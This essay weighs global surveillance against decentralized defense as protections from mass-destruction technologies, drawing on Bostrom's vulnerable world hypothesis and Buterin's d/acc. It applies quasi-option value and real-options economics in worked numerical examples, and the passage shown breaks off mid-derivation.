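# Irreversibility, Learning and the Choice Between Global Surveillance and Decentralized Defense

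## The choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense

Global surveillance and decentralized defense are two proposed ways of protecting civilization from technologies that would let a few people kill a great many. Global surveillance here means a worldwide system of monitoring and enforcement that could stop almost any attempt at mass destruction before it happens. Decentralized defense relies on many independent actors and protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, with no central monitor and with dangerous capabilities widely held. Choosing between them is hard because nobody knows how dangerous future technology will be and because either choice may be impossible to undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision should require greater expected benefits when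 waiting will bring information. Whether their result favors waiting in this case depends on what would happen in the meantime.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Much of the case for global surveillance goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

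Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left the "semi-anarchic default condition." He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, which has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

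Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose it had needed only a battery, some glass and a metal object. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but people would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass, but shards would still have been everywhere. Sooner or later the method would have become widely known. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people, each able to destroy a city.

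A weapon can threaten civilization even if it is hard to make, provided it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

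Bostrom argues that gentler remedies would fail. Secrecy does not prevent rediscovery, control of materials does not work when the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence does not stop people who accept being caught. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of attackers a future weapon would require is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He concludes that a general remedy needs both preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction and global governance strong enough to bind every state. Otherwise, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens could harbor an attacker capable of causing the catastrophe. Global governance would also deal with dangers from states themselves, such as a weapon that rewards whichever side strikes first. As an example of the policing,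 Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones, whose feed software interprets in real time. If it cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system, and he says outright that he offers no judgment on the overall balance of arguments. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He claims that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favor surveillance and global governance, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that they must weigh it against everything else. One opposing consideration he names is that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, since the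 rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He also notes that such a system would take years to build and that the warning could come too late, which bears on whether it is safe to wait.

### Doubts about the remedy

Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain sealed in an inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark can start a blaze that crosses the planet. Nielsen admits that he has not done the detailed calculations. Earth may also hold recipes for this kind of destruction. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely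 to appear even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He treats the two as ends of a continuum.

He doubts Bostrom's remedy, global surveillance. It is not at all clear to him that any benefit would be worth living under such a regime, and he suspects that there are other ways out, though he does not say what they are. His one constructive proposal is that he would like researchers to look for a "provably beneficial" form of surveillance, with very strong guarantees of privacy and liberty, that could still detect and suppress catastrophic threats. He is encouraged by how badly designed existing systems are. Most have had little outside oversight and no competition, which leaves obvious improvements to try. Nobody has a working design yet, but one would make Bostrom's remedy much less harmful to privacy and liberty.

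A harsher objection is that the remedy would add to the danger. A world state charged with stopping every attack would have to stay in power, which would give it a motive to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might unsettle its rule. It would also want better weapons than its subjects have, so it would search for black balls itself. Having the power to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee the will to solve it. Governments subsidize fossil fuels within their own borders, even though no foreign rival forces them to. How much this counts against Bostrom depends on whether good institutional design could restrain such a state. The record of existing states is discouraging, though no one has built an institution of the kind he describes.

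People who object in this way tend to put their hope in antidotes. Suppose the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralizes it. Drawing them one at a time carries an even chance of getting the black ball first, but drawing both together is safe. With many such pairs, broader and faster research shortens the periods in which a danger exists without its antidote. This reasoning is sound if every danger has an antidote that works and arrives soon enough, but Bostrom worries that some dangers may have none.

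### Defensive acceleration

The best-known program for building antidotes is Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain network Ethereum, published the essay "My techno-optimism" in late 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but cared more about its direction. He disliked rescue plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site).

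A year later Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated the core idea, which is to build technologies that shift the balance between offense and defense toward defense without giving central authorities more power. He has in mind defenses against disease, physical attack, hacking and disinformation. He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks but may miss this one. People's pocket air testers can detect the virus within a day of its sequencing, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Filtered air has already slowed transmission. If about 60 percent of people then put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, the disease is gone in two months.

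Nobody in Buterin's hypothetical scenario wears a freedom tag, the surveillance device Bostrom imagined, but Buterin also chose the virus. Filters and masks may hold back a germ five times worse than Covid and still fail against one that an attacker designed to get past them.

Buterin argues that central control comes in degrees and that the center is often itself the source of the risk. He cites Covid, which may have begun with research that several major governments funded, and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne. The origin of the pandemic remains in dispute. Even if he is right about both examples, they show officials making errors and are little evidence of whether a central monitor would catch a deliberate attacker. He does not reject all central control. If liability rules proved too weak to contain artificial intelligence, he would support a capability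 to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He regards this as a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do whatever today's supercomputers can in about five years.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc (2025)* divides Buterin's program along two axes, offense against defense and large groups against small ones. The distinction is useful because a technology can do well on one axis and badly on the other. A missile shield, for example, is defensive, but only a powerful state can run it. Buterin needs protective tools that small groups can operate, and someone has to pay for them. Nielsen points out that much of safety is a public good, which markets undersupply, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had explained how to make protective technology pay for itself. Buterin has since devoted much of his 2025 essay to ways of funding such work.

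### Offense dominance and defense dominance

The choice involves a disagreement about values and a more basic one about what technology will allow. Bostrom calls technology mature when it is close to the limit of what anyone could feasibly achieve. Once technology is mature, decentralized defense works against attackers in a defense-dominant world but fails in an offense-dominant one.

A vulnerability is permanent if no protective technology is possible, but otherwise it can be temporary. A new method of making pathogens, for example, might leave everyone exposed for a decade, until cheap vaccines became available. Such a world would eventually be defense-dominant, but enormous numbers of people could die first. Bostrom's hypothesis could therefore be true of a defense-dominant world, if the exposed period were dangerous enough.

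A world is offense-dominant if small groups can devastate civilization through even one field, because strong defenses in other fields do not make up for it. Perfectly secure computers, for example, would not stop a pandemic. Biology is the obvious candidate for such a field. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but thinks later improvements could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. Physics alone does not determine the balance, since, as Nielsen observes, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. People may therefore have some influence over whether their world is offense-dominant, and Buterin's program depends on their having it.

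If the world is offense-dominant, decentralized defense ends in catastrophe, and global surveillance is the better architecture despite its drawbacks, provided that its operators do not cause a catastrophe themselves. Buterin expects such a world to face either a constant risk of disaster or a self-appointed protector who establishes himself permanently at the top. In a defense-dominant world, independent defenders can keep people safe, so a global monitor would expose everyone to abuse in exchange for protection they could have had without it.

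The choice would be fairly easy for anyone sure of which world we live in, but no one has good grounds for being sure. Nielsen notes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. Even inventing a technology that wiped out humanity would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

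### Degrees of irreversibility

A wrong choice would matter less if people could correct it. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or if they can undo it only at a loss so great that it narrows later choices. Irreversibility comes in degrees. A city that lays a tramline can tear it up, lose some money and run buses instead, so its decision falls short of the definition. A country that floods a valley for a dam can drain it a generation later, but its decision meets the definition because by then it has spent a fortune and the farms are gone. The extinction of a species is more irreversible still, because no amount of money can repair it.

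Global surveillance and decentralized defense could each lead to a nearly irreversible loss. Surveillance could entrench a world regime. Its rulers would control the tools that detect and stop opposition, and their subjects might be unable to remove them even after everyone could see that the system was unnecessary, although how likely that is remains open to argument. Decentralized defense could spread a dangerous capability that nobody can recall. Once millions of people have the instructions and equipment for a weapon, no authority can be certain of collecting every copy. Surveillance may then no longer be an option, since a system able to watch a few hundred laboratories might be unable to watch millions of garages.

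Governments could also commit to neither for now. Ten more years of work on vaccines, sensors and pathogens might show whether defenders can keep up, and governments that had kept both options open could act on the answer. But the dangerous knowledge would also spread during those years.

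## The Arrow–Fisher–Henry result: why learning favors keeping a choice open

If we assume for now that nothing dangerous spreads while governments wait, how much would ten years of research on vaccines, sensors and pathogens be worth to them? Economists answered a question of the same form in the early 1970s, in debates about dams, roads and wilderness. Studies of pollution damage had tended to treat uncertain outcomes as certain. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined how uncertainty about a project's environmental costs affects the decision to build it. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the project's net benefits, so an efficient policy would restrict the project to some extent.

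### The wild-land model

The economist Michael Hanemann later rewrote the argument in clearer notation, which *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) also uses. A planner controls a tract of wild land for two periods, the present and the future. In each period the planner can develop the land or leave it alone, but development is permanent. The planner knows what each choice would bring in the first period but not in the second, mostly because nobody knows what the wild land contains. One of its plants might be the source of a drug, or none might be useful.

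Let d₁ be the first-period decision, with 1 for developing the whole tract and 0 for preserving it, and let d₂ be the amount developed in the second period. First-period benefits are B₁(d₁), and second-period benefits are B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ is the unknown facts about the land. The planner wants the highest expected total benefit over both periods. The expected value, written E, is the average of the possible benefits weighted by their probabilities.

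Consider first a planner who preserves the land now and will learn nothing more about θ. The expected value of preserving is then

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This planner works out the average benefit of preserving in the second period and the average benefit of developing, and takes the larger. A planner who will learn θ before the second period can do better:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

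Only the order of the steps changes. The informed planner learns the facts first and then picks the better use of the land, so the planner's expected value averages the value of the best choice in each case.

If the planner develops at once, later information has no value because the planner can no longer act on it. The land stays developed whatever the planner learns, so V̂(1) and V*(1) both equal B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

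Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a planner who has held off:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0).

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from being able to use information that arrives later. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If a planner's best course is to develop the land immediately, the planner gains nothing from information that would arrive later. The land's quasi-option value can still be positive, because it measures what that information would be worth if the planner waited.

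### Why it is never negative

Whatever θ turns out to be, the informed planner gets at least as much as either preserving or developing would bring. The informed planner's average is therefore at least as high as the average from either always preserving or always developing. The uninformed planner can get only the better of those two averages, so the informed planner does at least as well on average. Fisher and Hanemann get the same result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions, since taking a maximum is a convex operation.

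Quasi-option value is zero, however, if developing is the better use of the land under every possible θ, because the news will never change the decision and there is no reason to wait for it. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, shows that in a more general model of resource use with many periods, the prospect of better information likewise matters only if some possible messages are good news and some are bad.

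The proof does not require the planner to dislike risk. It applies even to a planner who values a coin flip for $100 the same as a certain $50, because waiting leads to better decisions on average. Arrow and Fisher added the prefix "quasi" to separate their idea from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which does depend on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. The case for waiting to decide about surveillance therefore does not rest on fear of new institutions, and someone without that fear should accept it too if its assumptions hold.

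Quasi-option value is also how much higher the planner's threshold for development should be when news is coming. Suppose development has the higher expected benefits in the second period. A planner who ignores the coming news will then develop if first-period benefits favor development at all, while one who expects news should develop only if B₁(1) exceeds B₁(0) by more than the quasi-option value. Graham-Tomasi describes this value as a tax on development, set so that a planner who ignores the news makes the same decision as one who takes it into account.

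Fisher and Hanemann work through a partly real example. Searchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. A breeder might one day use it to produce corn that farmers need not replant every year, but only if nobody had cleared the land first. Fisher and Hanemann assume a one-in-four chance that preserving the land brings any such benefit. Although the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, the quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should wait unless current benefits favor development by more than that. The figures only illustrate the method, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating," since the plant's discovery had already removed some of the uncertainty.

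Estimates of quasi-option value from real decisions are scarce and vary a good deal. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, either at once or after a year in which they could learn more. The compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people. The theory establishes that quasi-option value is not negative, but its size has to be estimated case by case.

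### Henry's ring road

Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which considers a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proves that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. He called this the irreversibility effect. Economists now use the term for the general result that expecting to learn more makes it optimal to commit less to an irreversible course today. In a second 1974 paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, Henry used "option value" for what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

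Relying on the average value of the forests could mislead the planners of such a road, because the average leaves out the benefit of waiting. Suppose they think that later Parisians will probably value the forests a little less than the highway. Judged by the average, the highway comes out ahead, and they fell the trees. But the average combines two quite different futures, one in which the forests turn out to be precious and one in which hardly anyone misses them. Planners who wait to learn which future they face can keep the forests in the first case and still build the road in the second.

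The wild-land model yields the same result. Learning raises the value of holding off from V*(0) to V̂(0) and does not change the value of developing. So whenever a planner who expects news would develop, a planner who uses averages would develop too. But in some cases the planner who uses averages develops while the planner who expects news rightly waits. These are Henry's excess irreversible decisions.

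The reasoning is certain to hold only for an all-or-nothing choice. Fisher and Hanemann prove their result for a planner who either develops the whole tract or leaves all of it alone. Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changing when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. Graham-Tomasi finds that the irreversibility effect can fail in the most general version of his model, but that it holds for standard problems of extracting a resource, such as a mine or a fishery, with fairly ordinary payoffs. This limitation matters for surveillance because a comparison of full surveillance with none leaves out partial systems that governments could build, such as one that monitors only the companies that synthesize DNA.

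### A numerical example

The all-or-nothing version can still be applied to the choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose decentralized defense is worth 100 if it holds and 0 if it fails. Global surveillance is worth 50 in either case, because it prevents the catastrophe but people have to live under it and run the risk that its operators abuse it. The probability that the world is offense-dominant is 0.6.

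Surveillance corresponds to developing the land, because governments may be unable to dismantle it, and holding off corresponds to preserving the land. For simplicity, we assume that nothing is gained or lost during the wait.

If governments will never learn which world they are in, surveillance is the better choice, because its expected value is 50 and that of decentralized defense is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.

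Now suppose that governments will learn for certain whether offense or defense dominates, and can still build surveillance afterwards. With probability 0.6 they find that offense dominates, build the system and get 50. With probability 0.4 they find that defense dominates, rely on decentralized defense and get 100. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70. The best they could do without learning was 50, so the quasi-option value is 20. Building surveillance now would be a mistake, even though it is the better choice on present evidence.

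Governments that had to choose without learning more would choose surveillance. With probability 0.4 they would be wrong, and would end up with a monitored world worth 50 instead of a free one worth 100. Learning prevents that loss of 50, for an average gain of 0.4 × 50 = 20.

At a lower probability of offense dominance, learning prevents a different error. If that probability is 0.3, decentralized defense is worth 70, and governments that had to choose before learning more would rely on it. They would be wrong with probability 0.3 and get 0 instead of the 50 that surveillance would have given them, so quasi-option value is 0.3 × 50 = 15. Quasi-option value is greatest at a probability of 0.5, where the two options are equally good on present evidence.

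| Probability that offense dominates | Surveillance | Decentralized defense | Best choice without learning | Waiting and learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

A graph of quasi-option value against the probability is shaped like a tent, rising steadily to 25 in the middle and falling steadily to zero at either end. It is zero at the ends because someone who is already sure which world we live in has nothing to learn. The same shape appears in *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), which expresses quasi-option value in terms of financial options. Quasi-option value equals the value of a call (the right to buy an asset at a set price) or a put (the right to sell it at that price), whichever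 is worth less. Such a contract is worth most when nobody can tell which way the price will go.

How much people value life under surveillance matters as much as the probability. Someone who shares Nielsen's doubt that life under such a regime would be worth living might value surveillance at 10. With the probability of offense dominance back at 0.6, decentralized defense is then worth 40 on present evidence, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, and quasi-option value falls to 6. For someone who barely minds being watched and values surveillance at 90, quasi-option value is only 4. In both cases learning is worth less because one option is already well ahead, so switching to the other after learning more would gain less.

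### Quasi-option value and real options

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck make a similar argument about business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat the opportunity to make an irreversible investment as an option, which the firm uses up by investing. A firm should therefore not invest merely because the project would make money, since it might make more by waiting to see how the market develops.

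Dixit and Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory has a net present value of 600 if the firm builds it now. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected net present value is 773. The difference, 173, is the Dixit–Pindyck option value.

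Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this is the same thing as quasi-option value. He had a practical reason for wanting them to be the same, because environmental economists could then borrow from the much larger literature on investment and finance. He put the benefits from the wild-land model into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas, canceled the terms that appeared on both sides, and was left with exactly V̂(0) − V*(0).

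Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, replied that the proof was flawed. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value, which is the gain from information, and what they call the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting later when no information arrives. The postponement value is often negative because delay means going without something for a while.

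In the widget factory example, building now is worth 600 to the firm. Waiting a year is worth 545 if the firm learns nothing and 773 if it learns. Quasi-option value is the difference between these two ways of waiting, about 227. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the gain from waiting and learning over building now, about 173. It is lower because it includes the loss of 55 from the delay.

In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (2004), Aslaksen and Synnestvedt trace the disagreement to an assumption that neither side had stated. Fisher's cancellation works if the planner would wait even without expecting news. Mensink and Requate had considered a planner who would invest at once if no news were expected. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt show that the two values can be equal in Fisher's case, provided that both calculations make the same assumption about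 what happens if nobody invests. In Mensink and Requate's case, the values differ by the cost of the delay. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the equivalence holds only in special cases, so Mensink and Requate were right about the general claim.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that one has waited, from the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the net value of waiting given that one will learn. Both are 20 in the surveillance example, but only because waiting there involves no loss. Suppose waiting caused a loss of 5, perhaps from attacks in the meantime. Waiting would then be worth 65, only 15 more than building surveillance now. If the loss were 30, waiting would be worth 40, which is 10 less than building now, so governments should build at once. Quasi-option value would still be 20 in both cases.

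A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Whether to wait depends on the net value of waiting, which is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of committing to global surveillance now. This net value is 20 in the basic example and −10 when waiting costs 30. In the second case the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because nobody has to use an option that loses money. Terminology in this field is inconsistent, and the OECD's manual adds to the confusion. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments, which is much closer to Dixit and Pindyck's idea than to Hanemann's.

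Traeger also warns against an error in the other direction, which is to weigh a project's lead in a now-or-never comparison against quasi-option value alone. Suppose the probability of offense dominance is 0.9 and waiting again loses nothing. Surveillance is worth 50 and never building it is worth 10, so surveillance leads by 40. Quasi-option value is only 5. A planner who compared 40 with 5 would build immediately, even though waiting is worth 55 and building now only 50. The planner has forgotten that governments can wait and still build surveillance later, even if they learn nothing, which raises the value of holding off from 10 to 50. Traeger calls this gain of 40 the simple option value. His rule is to act now only if the project's lead is greater than the simple option value and quasi-option value together. Here they add up to 45, so governments should wait.

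### What the example assumes

The example takes three assumptions from the wild-land model and adds one of its own, and all four tend to make waiting look good.

The example adds the assumption that waiting causes no loss. The wild-land model allows for such a loss, because a planner who doesn't develop the land gives up first-period benefits. In the example, there would be a loss if an attacker could do serious harm during the ten years in which governments were deciding.

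The example also assumes that information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann call this a very important assumption and defend it for wild land, where people learn about a plant's medicinal properties by studying it, not by destroying its habitat. The assumption fails in some other cases, such as Graham-Tomasi's case of oil exploration in a wilderness, where finding out how much oil there is requires some development. Governments might likewise be unable to tell how well a monitoring system works until they have built some of it. The example simplifies further by assuming that they learn the truth with certainty, when ten years of research might only move the probability from 0.6 to 0.5.

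The model also has a single decision-maker. The owner of a forest can postpone a decision without worrying that somebody else will make it first. No government is in that position with global surveillance, because a rival may start building it while the government waits.

The most important assumption is that surveillance is the only irreversible option. A planner who preserves a forest can still clear it later, and governments in the example can still build surveillance after ten years of relying on decentralized defense. They could not do so if, during those years, a weapon had spread to so many people that no monitor could keep track of it.

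## Two irreversible losses that pull in opposite directions

If waiting can also cause an irreversible loss, the argument for keeping options open counts against waiting as well as against building surveillance. Economists met the same difficulty when they turned from studying wild land to studying pollution, where society risks a permanent loss whether it acts or not.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the two losses. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless. This sunk cost is a reason to wait for more information. But greenhouse gases released during the wait stay in the atmosphere for many years, even if governments later adopt drastic policies. Acting early prevents irreversible damage. Pindyck calls this a "sunk benefit," and it is a reason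 not to wait.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a policy whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. It ignores the sunk cost and the sunk benefit. The first omission makes immediate action look too good and the second makes it look too bad, by amounts that depend on the case.

### Pindyck's two-period model

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which society can adopt a policy now or wait ten years and then decide. Polluters emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and about 2 percent of the accumulated stock decays each year. The policy would end emissions permanently at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. Pindyck discounts future amounts at 4 percent a year.

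On average, adopting the policy now prevents harm with a present value of $2.5 billion. The policy costs $2 billion, so by an ordinary analysis it has a net benefit of $0.5 billion and society should adopt it. But the policy is worth its cost only if a ton does at least $16 of harm a year. A society that waits will adopt the policy if the harm rises to $30 and reject it if the harm falls to $10, so half the time it will save the whole $2 billion.

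What society gives up by adopting now is the expected saving from waiting, which Pindyck calls the opportunity cost:

opportunity cost = K × (1 − ½e^(−rT)),

where K is the cost of the policy, r the discount rate and T the length of the wait. Society avoids paying K today and has an even chance of paying it in ten years, when its present value will be about a third lower. The opportunity cost is $1.330 billion.

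Pindyck weighs this against the opportunity benefit, the harm that society prevents by acting now instead of waiting. Ten more years of emissions do harm worth $0.824 billion. If harm then turns out to be low, society never adopts the policy, and emissions after the tenth year add an expected $0.419 billion. The total is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

The margin is so narrow that a change in either irreversibility can reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year instead of 2, the opportunity cost stays the same, but the opportunity benefit rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion.

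Pindyck attributes this reversal to the greater irreversibility of the damage, but slower decay also means that each ton does more harm over its lifetime, which raises the harm the policy prevents from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. In Pindyck's formula, the decay rate matters only through this total. If the yearly harm per ton fell by a sixth at the same time, the total would return to $2.5 billion and waiting would again be better by $0.087 billion. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, observe that in Pindyck's related models, too, irreversible damage creates no option value. Delay in these models lets harm build up, but a society that has waited ten years can still adopt the policy and end all later emissions.

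Society also has more reason to act sooner if it can partly undo the policy. Suppose it can cancel the policy after ten years and recover some of the $2 billion cost. If harm turns out to be low, renewed pollution will do $1.25 billion of damage, so canceling makes sense only if society recovers more than that, or 62.5 percent of the cost. If it can recover 90 percent, the opportunity cost falls to $0.726 billion, because adopting the policy too early loses less money. The opportunity benefit falls less, to $0.824 billion, so acting now is better by $0.098 billion. Acting now and waiting are equally good when society can recover about 75 percent. Below that, society should wait, even if it could recover enough to make canceling worthwhile.

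Pindyck also considers a society that can choose how much to cut emissions, where each additional ton costs more to eliminate than the last. In his example, the best immediate cut is about 108,000 tons a year. A society that waits to learn the harm would cut 212,500 tons if it is high and about 4,000 if it is low, and waiting is better by $68 million. When he lowers the cost of eliminating the first ton from $4,000 to $1,000, acting at once becomes better by $76 million. Governments might likewise have good reason to build a cheap partial surveillance system at once and put off an expensive complete one.

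### Bad news, good news and the value of waiting

More uncertainty generally makes waiting more attractive, but only if it concerns outcomes in which acting now would prove a mistake. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) considers a firm that can make an irreversible investment now or wait a period. If it waits, the firm loses some output or pays more for construction, but it may learn that the investment would have been a mistake. Bernanke's rule is to invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

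When a firm decides whether to delay an investment, only the possible unfavorable outcomes matter. If it waited and heard very good news, it would invest anyway, so it would gain nothing from having waited. Economists call this the bad news principle, and Bernanke uses it to explain slumps in investment. For example, if oil exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last, firms may put off buying both energy-saving and energy-hungry machinery, even though either kind looks better than holding idle funds.

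Pindyck draws a "good news principle" from this. Learning that pollution does little harm is good news for society, but it is bad news for anyone who has just spent $2 billion to prevent it. He then widens the uncertainty by assuming that the yearly harm per ton will become either $0 or $40, which keeps the average at $20. The opportunity cost stays at $1.330 billion, but the opportunity benefit falls to $0.824 billion because continued pollution now does no damage in the low-harm case. The advantage of waiting therefore rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion.

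The whole change comes from the low-harm outcome, in which society would regret having acted early. If harm turns out to be high, the society that waited adopts the policy, so after the tenth year it has the same policy as a society that acted at once. The two differ only in the damage from ten years of emissions, and its expected value depends on the average harm per ton. For a fixed average, the value of waiting therefore depends only on the low-harm outcome.

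The model in Pindyck's 1998 paper, in which society can act at any moment, gives a similar result. The harm per ton changes at random and never settles down, and society should adopt the policy when harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level an ordinary analysis would require. The number γ is greater than 1 and falls as harm becomes more volatile, which raises the trigger level. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no upward trend in harm and a volatility of 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so harm must be twice as high as an ordinary analysis would require.

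The worst outcome matters little to the timing only if society can still adopt the policy after the wait. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) examines what happens when a firm may not be able to act later. The firm buys equipment now, and later it can sell some at a lower price or buy more at a higher one. It can sell later only if it invests now, so the chance to sell is a reason to invest now. But investing now uses up the chance to buy later, which is a reason to wait.

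Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to wait. If the firm can never sell its equipment or buy more, it should invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost. The details of the most favorable outcomes also matter again, because the firm cannot respond to very good news by expanding. Abel and colleagues find that when the firm can both sell and expand to some extent, only the middling outcomes matter. They call this the "Goldilocks principle."

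The corresponding worry about global surveillance is that governments will discover they need it when they can no longer build it. In that case, the severity of the worst outcome does affect whether they should wait.

### Adding foreclosure and reversibility to the example

Global surveillance is the sunk policy, because governments may be unable to recover the money they spend on it or restore the liberty it takes away. Proliferation is the pollutant, because dangerous capabilities accumulate while governments wait, and nobody can recall them.

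The running example needs two more probabilities to include these losses. The first, q, is the probability of foreclosure, which happens if dangerous capabilities spread so far during the wait that global surveillance can no longer work. It depends mostly on how fast the capabilities spread compared with how long a surveillance system takes to build. The second, φ, is the reversibility of surveillance, or the probability that governments dismantle the system if it proves unnecessary. It depends on who controls the system and what limits they are under. Pindyck uses φ for the share of the policy's cost that society can recover. As before, all the numbers are invented for illustration.

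The probability of offense dominance is still 0.6. Surveillance is worth 50 in either world, and decentralized defense is worth 100 if it holds and 0 if it fails. Assume also that a world that dismantles its surveillance system gets the full 100, as if it had never built one. If governments wait, they learn which world they are in, but in an offense-dominant world they can use the information only if foreclosure has not happened:

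value of waiting = 0.6 × [(1 − q) × 50 + q × 0] + 0.4 × 100 = 70 − 30q.

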